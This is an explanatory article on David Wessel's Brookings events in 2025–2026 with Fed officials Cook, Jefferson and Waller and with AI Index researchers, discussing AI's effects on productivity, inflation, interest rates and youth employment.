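# David Wessel's Brookings events on AI and the economy

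## Wessel's role at Brookings and the economic questions about AI

David Wessel is an American journalist who directs the Hutchins Center on Fiscal and Monetary Policy at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. Fiscal policy is government taxation and spending. Monetary policy is mostly setting interest rates, which in the United States is the job of the central bank, the Federal Reserve (the "Fed"). Between November 2025 and April 2026, Wessel took part in four public Brookings events at which AI's effect on the economy came up, three of them with members of the Fed's governing board. Only one of the four was announced as being about AI, and they did not form a series.

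According to Brookings, Wessel joined the institution in December 2013 after 30 years on the staff of The Wall Street Journal, where he was most recently economics editor and wrote the weekly Capital column. His books include *In Fed We Trust*, about the Fed under Ben Bernanke, and *Red Ink*, about the federal budget. He also sits on a committee of data users that advises the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US figures on jobs and productivity.

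In *Opening Remarks* (2026), the investor Glenn Hutchins said that he and Wessel had founded the center more than a decade earlier. Brookings describes the center's mission as improving fiscal and monetary policy and the public's understanding of them. The center produces working papers, explainers, a research newsletter, a running measure of how much government budgets add to or subtract from growth, and an online game about fixing the federal budget. Brookings has a separate program for AI.

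### The events

The Hutchins Center hosted two of the four events, which were interviews with Fed governors Lisa Cook, in Brookings' *Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2025), and Christopher Waller, in Brookings' *Fed Governor Christopher Waller* (2026). Brookings' *Supply-Side Factors and Inflation* (2026), a conference held between the two interviews, was opened and largely moderated by the Brookings economist Wendy Edelberg, but Wessel took over for the questions to Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair. According to Brookings, its AI program and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI hosted the session on the AI Index, the Stanford institute's annual statistical report on AI. Brookings (2026) lists Wessel for one conversation in that session's longer program.

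| Date | Title | Host | Speakers with Wessel | Wessel's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2025 | Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook: The outlook for the economy and monetary policy | Hutchins Center | Lisa Cook, Fed governor | Welcomed and interviewed Cook |
| February 6, 2026 | Supply-side factors and inflation: What have we learned? | Brookings; Wendy Edelberg of Economic Studies opened the conference | Philip Jefferson, Fed vice chair | Moderated the questions after Jefferson's keynote |
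| April 15, 2026 | Closing the data gap for AI policy: Lessons from the Stanford AI Index | Brookings AI and Emerging Technology Initiative, with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI | Ray Perrault, co-chair of the AI Index steering committee; Sharat Raghavan, LinkedIn | Held a conversation with both on economic and workforce data |
| April 21, 2026 | Fed Governor Christopher Waller: Transforming the Fed's operations for the 21st century | Hutchins Center | Christopher Waller, Fed governor | Welcomed and interviewed Waller |

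The first Wessel event on AI in the available record is from November 2025. None was found from 2023 through October 2025, though an interview with a Fed official in those years could have touched on AI.

Wessel mostly asks questions at these events, and they are poor evidence of what he believes, since an interviewer may put the other side's case or ask about something he already knows for the audience's benefit. Wessel often signals whether a view is his own. He introduced the optimistic case about AI to Jefferson with the words "there is one view", then asked about a complication. With Waller, he described an objection as "the argument I hear from the Reserve banks", the Fed's twelve regional banks. He said "in my opinion" when he spoke for himself about how the Fed's regional structure protects its independence from politicians. His choice of subjects may reveal slightly more about his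 views. For example, he advises the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and he pressed Jefferson on whether it would be good or bad if the bureau went away.

### Five concepts

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If a payroll office produces 400 pay slips in 40 hours of work, its productivity is 10 pay slips an hour. Software that lets the same people produce 500 in the same time raises it to 12.5. Pay slips and haircuts can't be added together, so statisticians measure a whole economy's output by adding up dollar values and then removing the effect of price changes. The second step is difficult when products improve. If this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, statisticians have to decide how much more output it represents.

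That decision can change the result considerably. Loa, Parry and colleagues (2026), in the center's newsletter, *Hutchins Roundup*, summarized work by Enghin Atalay of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and co-authors on the reported fall in US manufacturing productivity between 2009 and 2023. Official productivity figures rely on producer prices. Atalay's team instead used consumer price indexes, which adjust more for improving quality, and concluded that the official method had understated annual productivity growth by 0.35 percentage points for manufacturing as a whole and by 5.5 points for computers and electronics. The correction reversed the reported decline. The Hutchins Center also held a webinar on the subject, focused on the book *The Measure of Economies*, where David Byrne spoke on the digital economy, according to Brookings.

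Byrne, a Fed economist, also wrote a paper with three co-authors on the second concept, the general-purpose technology, which is one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, has these characteristics. They say it also belongs to a rarer class of inventions, such as the compound microscope, that make research itself quicker and cheaper. A technology that only helped office workers draft letters faster would eventually stop raising productivity, but one that speeds up research could keep raising it, because each year's discoveries would come sooner.

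Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy, and it can be very slow. Waller gave a good example in his talk, though he told the story for another purpose. The Fed built nationwide electronic payment systems in the 1960s, but check volumes didn't start to fall steeply until around the 1990s. In September 2001 the payment system still depended on leased airplanes to fly paper checks around the country. Check 21, a law from the early 2000s, opened the way to digital copies. The Fed's check-processing work then shrank so much that it closed branch operations, sold some buildings, and stopped running three check-processing shifts a day. The technology took about forty years to have its full effect on jobs, and that effect came partly through legislation.

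AI does not have to take forty years, because people can use a chatbot on equipment they already own, which was not true of the early payment networks. But a technology that works can still spread slowly until enough people have a reason to use it. Waller described a newer example of this when Wessel asked why FedNow, the Fed's instant payment service, had not grown faster. He answered that everybody wants to receive money instantly, but few people are in a hurry to send it.

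AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a bookkeeper's job consists of ten tasks of equal weight and AI could help with six, the job is 60% exposed, whether or not the bookkeeper uses AI. So an exposure figure does not show that AI is doing the work, let alone that it has replaced anybody. A firm whose bookkeepers are highly exposed could employ fewer of them, or it could keep them all and take on more clients.

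The neutral interest rate is the short-term rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If the neutral rate were 1% and inflation were 2%, a quoted rate of about 3% would be neutral.

### What one percentage point is worth

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity often differ by amounts that look small. If a worker produces $100 of goods and services an hour and productivity grows at an annual rate *g*, output per hour after *n* years is $100 × (1 + *g*)ⁿ.

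At 1.5% a year, the pace Jefferson gave for US business over the last business cycle before the pandemic, the worker's output rises 16% in ten years, to about $116 an hour. At 2.5% it rises 28%, to about $128, which is roughly a tenth more than at the slower rate. After twenty years the two figures are about $135 and $164. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at the slower rate and in 28 at the faster one.

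The extra $12 an hour at the ten-year mark could go to wages, profits, taxes or shorter working weeks. The arithmetic doesn't show who would get it. But a government with large debts, or a worker hoping for a raise, is in a very different position in the two cases, which is why economists argue so hard over a single percentage point.

The same calculation also shows why the argument is difficult to settle. After one year, $100 grows to $101.50 at 1.5% and $102.50 at 2.5%. Data revisions, recessions, and measurement problems like those Atalay's team found can easily hide a one-dollar difference. Someone who expects 2.5% and someone who expects 1.5% can therefore look at the same few quarters of figures without either changing their mind.

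### The questions the events return to

The other economic questions about AI depend on how fast it will raise productivity. Baily and colleagues note that the current trend in productivity growth already includes gains from earlier information technology, including older forms of AI, and that those gains are fading. Generative AI will lift growth above the trend only if it adds more than is being lost. Suppose, for illustration, that older technology supplies half a percentage point of a 1.5% trend and that its contribution drops to 0.2 points. Generative AI would then have to add 0.3 points a year just to keep growth at 1.5%, so even a substantial contribution could leave measured growth unchanged.

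Forecasters seem to take such frictions seriously. Loa and colleagues also summarized a survey in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and co-authors asked economists, other experts and the general public about growth, work and inequality under different speeds of AI progress. The economists put a 61% probability on moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive tasks and robots outperform them at most physical ones. Even then, the economists expected inflation-adjusted GDP growth to reach only 3.5% by 2050, which is surprisingly low given what the machines could do. Karger's team attributed the low forecast to slow diffusion and to other drags such as trade wars, climate change and demography, so a reader who expects faster diffusion has reason to doubt it.

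Whether AI is already eliminating jobs is a separate question from how productive it is, but the two are linked because growth in total output is roughly growth in output per hour plus growth in hours worked. If output grows by 2% and productivity by 1.5%, hours rise by about 0.5%. If productivity instead grows by 2.5%, hours fall by about 0.5%. Employment therefore depends on whether demand for what workers produce keeps up with their productivity. In the survey's rapid scenario, the economists thought it would not keep up entirely. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall to 55% by 2050, and attributed roughly half of the decline to AI.

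The same uncertainty appeared within one employer, the Fed, when Wessel asked Waller how to lead staff through organizational change. Waller, who oversees the operations of the Fed's regional banks, called AI "a tool" and said the Fed would train its people to use it and write its use into their performance plans. He said programmers could get more done with a model such as Anthropic's Claude doing much of the coding, and the Fed might not need quite as many of them. But he also had plenty of other work for them, since the Fed runs old software in languages that few people remember how to code in.

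The Fed was then reducing its headcount by 10% over two years, and Waller thought the cuts could go deeper in some areas. He discussed them as part of merging duplicated departments and did not attribute them to AI. An outside observer who saw the Fed adopting AI while cutting jobs could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI had caused the cuts. The April session with Perrault and Raghavan covered what data might distinguish such causes.

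Late in the interview Wessel asked Waller to look a couple of years ahead. Waller answered mostly with an analogy. He remembered when the regional banks were afraid to have the internet in the building, and he expected people to adapt to AI as they had adapted to the internet. He had made only modest use of AI himself. When he tried to get it to write a speech, the text held up for about 800 words and then went badly wrong. An analogy with past tools is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that AI will continue to need people to use it, an assumption that the survey's rapid scenario drops.

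Of the economic questions about AI, its effect on inflation and interest rates is the closest to the Hutchins Center's usual work. The hopeful argument is that faster productivity growth would offset the effect of higher wages on labor costs. If wages rise by 3.5% and productivity by 1.5%, the labor cost of each unit of output rises by about 2%, which matches the Fed's inflation target. If productivity grew by 2.5%, wages could rise by 4.5% for the same increase in unit cost. Firms could then pay workers more without raising prices faster, as Fortune (2026) explained in an article comparing the present with the mid-1990s, when Fed chair Alan Greenspan faced rising wages but subdued inflation.

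The timing may be less favorable, because companies are spending on data centers now, which adds to demand before most of the expected productivity gains arrive. Cook and Jefferson both had to address AI when explaining their economic outlooks, and Jefferson told Wessel why faster productivity growth could call for higher interest rates. The Fed has since formally assigned the subject to the Productivity and Jobs Task Force under Chair Kevin Warsh. The task force is charged with assessing how general-purpose technologies, including AI, are affecting the economy, so that the Fed can take those effects into account when setting policy. In a discussion of the task force, the economics blog Money and Banking pointed out that AI affects both of the goals Congress requires the Fed to pursue, maximum employment and stable prices.

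## Federal Reserve officials on AI, inflation and interest rates

### Lisa Cook at the Hutchins Center

AI was one of several issues facing Lisa Cook when she spoke at the Hutchins Center on November 3, 2025. The Fed had cut its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point the week before, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, although inflation was 2.8%, above the Fed's 2% target. A government shutdown had stopped many of the official statistics she normally used. President Trump had tried to remove her from the Fed's board in August. Federal courts had blocked the attempt, Brookings noted on its event page, and the Supreme Court was due to hear the case. Wessel told the audience that Cook would not answer questions about the case.

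AI took up only a few of the event's 50 minutes. In the Brookings transcript, it appears in two short paragraphs of Cook's speech, three exchanges with Wessel and a remark near the end. Cook said in the speech that the striking strength of business investment seemed mostly related to AI. She called AI a general-purpose technology like the steam engine and the personal computer, and expected moderate growth "supported by an AI productivity boom".

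Wessel asked Cook whether she was an optimist in the debate over whether AI is the next big thing or a bubble, and she said she mostly was. Cook had studied the economics of innovation for 20 years before joining the Fed, and she thought generative AI could make new ideas arrive faster, which might be a "game changer" for productivity. But she also called herself "still skeptical". She pointed to a National Academies report with vastly different estimates of AI's economic effect, and said she was watching for large job losses. She agreed with Wessel's summary that AI is a big deal but its effects are unknown.

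Wessel's third question was whether a view about AI and productivity plays any part in setting interest rates. Cook said it "absolutely" does, because inflation should be lower in the long run if the economy can produce more with fewer inputs. She added that nobody knows the order of events, including when the new ideas will come and when most firms will have adopted the technology. Wessel then moved on to financial stability, and Cook did not say whether a productivity gain should change interest rates today if its timing is unknown.

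Audience members asked about jobs, private lending, bank regulation, immigration and tariffs, but not about AI. Cook raised AI herself when a Bloomberg reporter pressed her about the labor market. She said some employers were threatening to dismiss workers who didn't learn to use AI tools. She wanted to see actual layoffs before drawing conclusions, since the threats could just be a way of getting people to use the tools.

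### Demand first, supply later

Philip Jefferson came closer to answering the question about timing in his speech at Brookings on February 6, 2026. Wessel moderated the Q&A afterward. Jefferson (2026), in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*, reported that US business productivity grew by 2.2% a year from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025, up from 1.5% over the previous business cycle. He attributed the faster growth mainly to labor-saving technology that firms bought when workers were scarce early in the pandemic, and to an unusual number of new companies, many of them in high-tech industries. He said AI might be having some early effects, but most economists expected the bulk of its gains to come later.

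A Bloomberg reporter asked how much of the increase Jefferson attributed to the AI boom. Wessel, who was reading the audience's questions aloud, rephrased this as whether anything besides AI was driving productivity. Jefferson noticed the change and answered the original question, saying that he didn't know and that reasonable people could disagree.

The spending on AI, in contrast, was already happening. A company that builds a data center hires electricians and buys chips, steel and power this year, but the economy's capacity grows only once the center is running and its customers have learned to use it productively. Suppose an economy can produce $100 of goods and services at current prices, and people want to buy exactly that much. If data-center construction adds $1 of spending, buyers want $101 of output, and prices tend to rise. If AI has raised capacity to $103 a few years later,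 but spending has reached only $102, there is downward pressure on prices. Jefferson concluded that unless the Fed offset the extra demand, AI could raise inflation temporarily, even if it eventually makes the economy much more productive.

Electricity is one example. Earlier that day Peter Orszag, chief executive of the investment bank Lazard, told the same conference that retail power prices had risen by about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour over a few years, or roughly $500 a year for an average family, according to the Brookings transcript. AI was one of several causes. Supply could not respond quickly because buyers of gas turbines faced a wait of three to four years. Orszag thought new capacity might eventually turn the shortage into a glut. But that could take five or ten years, and a central bank can't expect households to disregard their bills in the meantime.

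### Why faster growth can raise interest rates

The argument so far concerns a temporary burst of inflation. Jefferson also made the less familiar point that higher productivity growth would lead the Fed to set higher rates rather than lower ones, and Wessel asked him to explain why.

Jefferson thought that if faster productivity growth persisted and other things stayed equal, it would probably raise the neutral rate, "at least temporarily". The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. People who expect their incomes to grow faster spend more now and save less, while firms that expect each machine or server to produce more borrow more to invest. With less saving available and more demand for it, the interest rate that balances the two rises.

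He gave the mechanism in words. The textbook version comes from the Ramsey model, in which a typical household chooses between spending now and saving for later:

r = ρ + θg

- **r** is the neutral rate, after inflation.
- **ρ** (rho) is impatience, the return the household would need to put off spending even if its consumption were never going to grow.
- **g** is the growth rate of consumption per person, which in the long run follows productivity growth.
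- **θ** (theta) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to the household as it gets richer. With θ = 1, a household that consumes 1% more values an extra dollar about 1% less.

A household that saves a dollar gets 1 + r dollars next year. It will be richer by then, so each of those dollars will be worth less to it, by a factor of (1 + g)^θ. Impatience reduces their value by another factor of 1 + ρ. The household is content with its saving when the return exactly offsets both reductions, which means 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ. For small percentages, this is very close to the formula above.

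If ρ = 0.5% and θ = 1, growth of 1.5% implies a neutral rate of 2%. If growth rises by half a point to 2%, the neutral rate rises by half a point to 2.5%. With θ = 2, the same increase in growth would raise the neutral rate by a full point.

By Jefferson's figures, productivity growth had risen from 1.5% to 2.2%. If households came to see the increase as permanent, and θ is 1, the neutral rate would rise by 0.7 percentage points. If the Fed kept its interest rate unchanged, it would then be stimulating the economy by nearly as much as if it had made three quarter-point cuts. This mattered in February because Jefferson believed that 1.75 percentage points of cuts since mid-2024 had brought the Fed's rate roughly to neutral.

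The formula is better at showing the direction of a change in interest rates than its size. It leaves out foreign savings and population aging, which also move interest rates, and it assumes that all households are alike and expect to share in the growth. The Fed also cannot observe the neutral rate directly. Jefferson told Wessel that the rate describes a long-run balance that never arrives, because "something is always happening".

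He was not calling for higher rates. In the same speech, he said strong productivity growth might help bring inflation down, and that inflation could resume its fall toward 2% in the second half of the year if there were no other major shocks, which he called "a strong assumption". The assumption did not hold. War with Iran pushed up gasoline prices, and inflation rose from 2.9% in December 2025 to 3.8% in April 2026.

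### The case for lower rates

Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, has made the best-known case that AI could allow lower interest rates. According to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, he has argued that AI could make the economy efficient enough to grow faster without worsening inflation, which would leave the Fed room to cut rates. At a Fed conference in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, Warsh said AI could change the speed of innovation itself, in which case "growth could be sustained at a level substantially higher than the long-run average."

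This argument holds if capacity grows ahead of spending. Suppose AI lets the economy produce 3% more each year, but households and firms, not yet convinced, increase their spending by only 2%. Firms then have unsold goods and idle staff, inflation falls, and the Fed can cut rates to bring spending up to what the economy can produce. In Jefferson's account, people spend in anticipation, before the capacity exists, so the two men could accept each other's arithmetic and still recommend different interest rates for the same month.

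In a speech at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026, Warsh himself asked whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, "And if so, when?", as quoted by Irwin (2026) in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*. The columnist Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, called Warsh's view a long-run bet at a time when AI was clearly adding to inflation. Jefferson had said in February that AI investment could raise inflation, and by November 19 he was warning that it was doing so, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026).

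The disagreement is mostly about timing, but waiting would not resolve one problem for Warsh. In the formula, the neutral rate stays high for as long as growth does, so it should be highest in Warsh's most hopeful scenario, in which growth stays substantially above its long-run average. Lower rates fit better with a transition in which capacity has jumped and spending has yet to catch up, so Warsh could be right about AI and still have only a limited period in which to cut.

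### Cook after the Brookings interview

Cook developed her answer to Wessel at other institutions' events, none of which he moderated. She had raised her doubts about timing before the interview, on a panel at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in August 2025. She said there that AI could be disinflationary but that policymakers might not be able to rely on it "within a certain given period of time", according to American Banker's *Fed's Cook warns against assuming AI will counter inflation*. She was warning against the idea that a government could raise prices through trade policy and count on AI to bring them back down.

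In her May 2026 speech at Stanford University, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026) said that chips, other high-tech equipment and software had become significantly more expensive, and that wages in specialist construction trades had picked up notably. Companies had carried out only a small part of the more than $1.5 trillion of data-center plans they had announced, so much of the demand was still to come. She favored holding interest rates steady but was prepared to raise them.

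At Oakland Tech Week on September 28, she said she expected productivity gains to bring "modest disinflation within the next few years", Irwin reported, but too late to offset the pressure on prices in the rest of 2026. She said that if demand pushes up chip prices, the increase should ease as manufacturers catch up, and raising interest rates for the whole economy to stop it could be a mistake. She was more worried about higher costs for construction labor and energy, since businesses that have nothing to do with AI pay them too.

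In September, Cook joined a unanimous vote to raise the Fed's rate by a quarter of a point. On October 1, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, she named AI's push on inflation as one of her main concerns for 2027, according to *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* (Saphir, 2026). Less than a year earlier, she had told Wessel that AI should lower inflation in the long run. She still thought so, but that long-run view had become less useful to her in deciding what to do next.

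At the National Association for Business Economics conference in Washington on February 24, 2026, Cook raised her other concern, unemployment that lower interest rates might not reduce. In an ordinary recession, a firm lays off its bookkeepers because customers stop buying, and lower rates revive sales until the firm needs the bookkeepers again. If the firm's sales are strong and it lays them off because software does their work, a rate cut would bring in more customers, but the firm could serve them with more software. The extra spending might push up prices across the economy before it got the bookkeepers hired. Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, said the Fed would then face a tradeoff between unemployment and inflation, and that education and workforce policies might be better suited to the problem.

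She was describing a possibility. Overall unemployment was 4.3% and layoffs were low, although demand for some workers, notably coders, had fallen.

In the same remarks, she agreed with Jefferson that the neutral rate might be higher than before the pandemic, and gave the boom in AI investment as a reason. But she thought this could reverse once the productivity gains were more fully realized, or if AI shifted income toward people who were already well off. Richer households tend to save a larger share of their income, and more saving lowers the neutral rate. The textbook formula leaves out this effect because it models only one household. In the panel discussion that followed, ArcaMax reported, Cook said AI's impact might take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics. The Fed normally sets interest rates eight times a year, so on her estimate it would make 40 to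 80 decisions before the impact was clear in those statistics.

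## Jobs, productivity and missing data, April 2026 onward

The Fed officials could only guess when AI would show up in economy-wide statistics. On April 15, 2026, Wessel asked two people with more detailed data what they could already see. Ray Perrault, a computer scientist at the nonprofit research institute SRI International, co-chairs the AI Index steering committee. Sharat Raghavan directs economic research at LinkedIn. Brookings published the transcript as *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026).

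### What the data leave out

Wessel first asked why data on AI's economic effects is hard to collect. Perrault said the AI Index is meant to report the same measures every year and for every country, and both are difficult. He most wanted a count of the people in each country who can develop new AI technology, which he thought mattered more than the money invested in companies. Research grants are a poor substitute because the same sum doesn't buy the same research everywhere. An American grant mostly pays for graduate students and perhaps a professor's summer salary, while European professors draw a salary for all 12 months. For China, he suggested estimating this count from the number of published papers, since a researcher can write only so many a year.

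Wessel had expected him to talk about ordinary workers, and turned to Raghavan for that instead. Raghavan said there was a lot of data on AI exposure, skills and adoption, but that AI being able to do a task doesn't mean it is more productive than a person.

Raghavan said job postings asking for AI skills had risen 70%. LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) counts only 3% of US members as having AI skills, because its definition requires two AI engineering skills or a job in AI engineering, so an accountant who uses a chatbot all day doesn't count. Neither figure measures how much anybody produces.

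### Young workers and hiring

Wessel then asked how much AI was affecting the workforce. He cited falling employment among young software developers, many small studies that found productivity gains, and a third of organizations expecting to cut staff, but said there had been no large-scale job losses so far. Perrault said it had clearly become harder for recent graduates to find work, but he was less sure that AI was the reason.

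The figure on young developers comes from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was close to 20% below its 2022 peak, while employment of older developers grew. The report's list of highlights gives 2024 as the start of the fall, which makes it look much faster than it was.

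Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their payroll study and looked beyond software in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed group 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

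Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. They also compared workers within the same firm so that a company-wide hiring freeze wouldn't look like an effect of AI. Those estimates still point in the same direction, but they have become more sensitive to the choice of statistical method.

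By contrast, Raghavan told Wessel that LinkedIn's data showed a very similar hiring pattern in more exposed and less exposed occupations. LinkedIn's hiring rate, the share of members who add a new employer to their profile in the month the job begins, fell 23% in the United States between October 2019 and October 2025. Across countries, it fell 5% in administrative work, 13% in customer support and 32% in marketing, all of which are highly exposed. It fell 34% in consulting, which is not among the five most exposed functions. LinkedIn also found that entry-level hiring had moved much like experienced hiring.

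One result measures employment and the other measures hiring, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a company has 100 junior and 100 senior developers, and normally replaces 30 juniors and 10 seniors a year. If it cuts both kinds of hiring by a fifth, it ends the year with 94 juniors and 98 seniors. The same percentage cut in hiring therefore reduces employment more among the young. But that doesn't explain why young people in exposed occupations did worse than young people elsewhere, which is the more important finding in the payroll data.

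Unemployment data give some support to LinkedIn's side. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.94 points among the least exposed, according to research that Stanford HAI summarizes. But these figures cover all ages, so they could easily miss a problem confined to people in their early twenties.

The forecast that a third of organizations will cut staff comes from a 2025 McKinsey survey, in which 43% expected little or no change. The figure is a share of organizations, so a company planning to shrink by 3% counts as much as one planning to shrink by 25%. In another survey that Stanford HAI cites, 6,000 executives in four countries expected AI to reduce employment by only 0.7% over three years.

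### Other reasons for weak hiring

Perrault offered two explanations that don't depend on AI doing workers' jobs. Companies may have overhired during the pandemic, or they may prefer to spend their money on hardware and data centers.

Overhiring probably explains some of the layoffs, but it fits the payroll data badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in AI-exposed occupations had already lost their pandemic employment gains relative to their peers by November 2022, and that their relative employment kept falling afterward.

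The data-center explanation is plausible given the sums involved. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centers could require investment worth 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. If the explanation is right, people are losing jobs because AI spending is taking up their employers' budgets. But this would probably happen mostly at technology firms, and the gap for young workers remains when the payroll study excludes those firms.

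LinkedIn attributes most of the change in US hiring over three years to interest rates, largely because the two moved together. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points out that the Fed began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and this timing supports LinkedIn's explanation. But the gap for young workers kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains after adjusting for how strongly higher rates affect different jobs.

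Raghavan's own explanation was uncertainty about what AI will be able to do, which he distinguished from the effects of AI itself. An employer who would normally hire a junior analyst may wait a year to see whether software can do the job, because waiting costs much less than hiring somebody and then laying them off. This explanation is the hardest to rule out because it predicts the pattern in the payroll data, which show weak hiring in exposed occupations without many layoffs. Later data could help distinguish it from the others, since employers who were only waiting should start hiring again if the software disappoints.

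AI could also increase employment in an occupation exposed to it. Raghavan noted that many large technology firms had added software engineers the previous year, perhaps because cheaper software increases demand for it. If AI halves the work needed for each program and customers order three times as many, total work rises by half. He saw more weakness among copywriters and in some early-career legal jobs.

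Shapero (2026), LinkedIn's chief operating officer, was more optimistic, writing in *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data* that AI had been a source of job growth. More than half of those jobs, about 774,000 worldwide, were for data annotators, who label and check the material that AI systems learn from. These jobs may be little help to American graduates who wanted to write software.

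### The programmers who wouldn't work without AI

Perrault then cited a study in which AI made highly experienced software engineers less productive. He said the researchers could not repeat it because too few programmers would work without AI. In Brookings' automated transcript, he says the study was "from Meta", but he almost certainly meant METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The AI Index report he helped oversee describes METR's trial in the same terms.

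Fortune reported that METR recruited 16 experienced developers for the original trial and that they expected AI to speed them up. They worked on their own open-source projects between February and June 2025. METR randomly allowed AI for some tasks and banned it for others, then compared the times. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026).

Contrary to Perrault's account, METR ran a second trial, but it doesn't trust the results. The trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

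Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged participation. If a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI halves the time on five of them but makes no difference to the rest, AI saves 25% overall. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial includes only six tasks, and the measured saving falls to about 8%.

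METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers also worked on something else while running several AI agents at once, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. By early 2026, METR believed AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before, though METR could not say by how much. The original slowdown is evidence about early-2025 tools but a poor guide to current ones.

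Other trials found gains from the start. Stanford HAI lists trials in which customer support agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour and developers completed 26% more code changes. Less experienced workers often benefited most. That makes the decline in junior hiring a little surprising, since AI would seem to make junior employees better value. But employers may hire fewer of them if each can do more work.

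During this part of the session, Wessel said he thought AI was highly likely to raise productivity over time. He said the challenge was to work out how quickly it would spread, because the speed strongly affects how much AI disrupts the labor market.

Some simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose AI eventually removes 10% of the jobs in an occupation that 3% of workers leave each year. If this takes ten years, employers can cut 1% a year without layoffs by filling two of every three vacancies. If it takes two years, they have to cut 5% a year, which would require layoffs even if they hired nobody. Even over ten years, a third of the openings disappear, so gradual diffusion can avoid layoffs and still be hard on people looking for a first job.

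### Immigration and public trust

Wessel then asked how much a decline in immigration threatens American innovation. Sha Sajadieh, the AI Index's lead author, had just told the audience that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017. Perrault, an immigrant himself, said turning away brilliant people was "shooting ourselves in the foot."

Despite the drop, the United States still gained more AI talent than it lost in 2025, by 1.2 people per 10,000 LinkedIn members, according to Stanford HAI. But if Perrault is right that skilled people matter more than money, record investment could hide a problem that takes years to appear.

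Wessel's last question was how policymakers could make people more confident that the country can handle AI. Sajadieh had said that only 33% of Americans expect AI to improve their jobs or the job market, and about 31% trust the government to regulate it. Raghavan described the principles LinkedIn and its parent company, Microsoft, use for responsible AI. He also said LinkedIn's recruiting tools are meant to assess applicants' skills instead of where they studied or live. Perrault thought public confidence depended largely on whether people benefit from AI tools and can trust the results. He compared AI with the early internet, where people had to learn not to believe everything.

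Wessel wasn't satisfied. He said people have two different fears, and one is that their children won't be able to get a job. The other is of stranger harms, such as people falling in love with a chatbot or killing themselves, which he said frighten people "in a way that the electric typewriter didn't."

The distinction exposes a weakness in Perrault's answer. More accurate AI might reassure someone who worries about false information, but it gives a parent more reason to worry about a child's job prospects, and it doesn't do much about emotional attachment to a chatbot. Fears about jobs call for economic policy, and fears about attachment call for something closer to product safety, so a government could deal well with one and still leave people distrustful because of the other.

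### Questions from the audience

Wessel took three questions together and told each panelist to pick one, and nobody picked the first, which was about the Solow paradox. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Jeff Alexander of the research institute RTI International, who asked the question, said managers had needed a long time to learn what computers were good for, and asked how far their hopes for AI now exceeded their understanding of it. Wessel shortened this to "How long is the gap?"

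The AI Index report offers a partial answer, the "J-curve", which Brynjolfsson has used to interpret recent US productivity figures. Suppose a firm takes five of its 100 employees off their usual work for a year to redesign it around AI. Measured output falls about 5%, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. If the redesign later lets the same 100 people produce 10% more than before, productivity jumps. The J-curve is plausible, but it fits almost any early data. Its proponents can read weak productivity as the dip and strong productivity as the recovery, so no one can test the idea until they say when the recovery should come.

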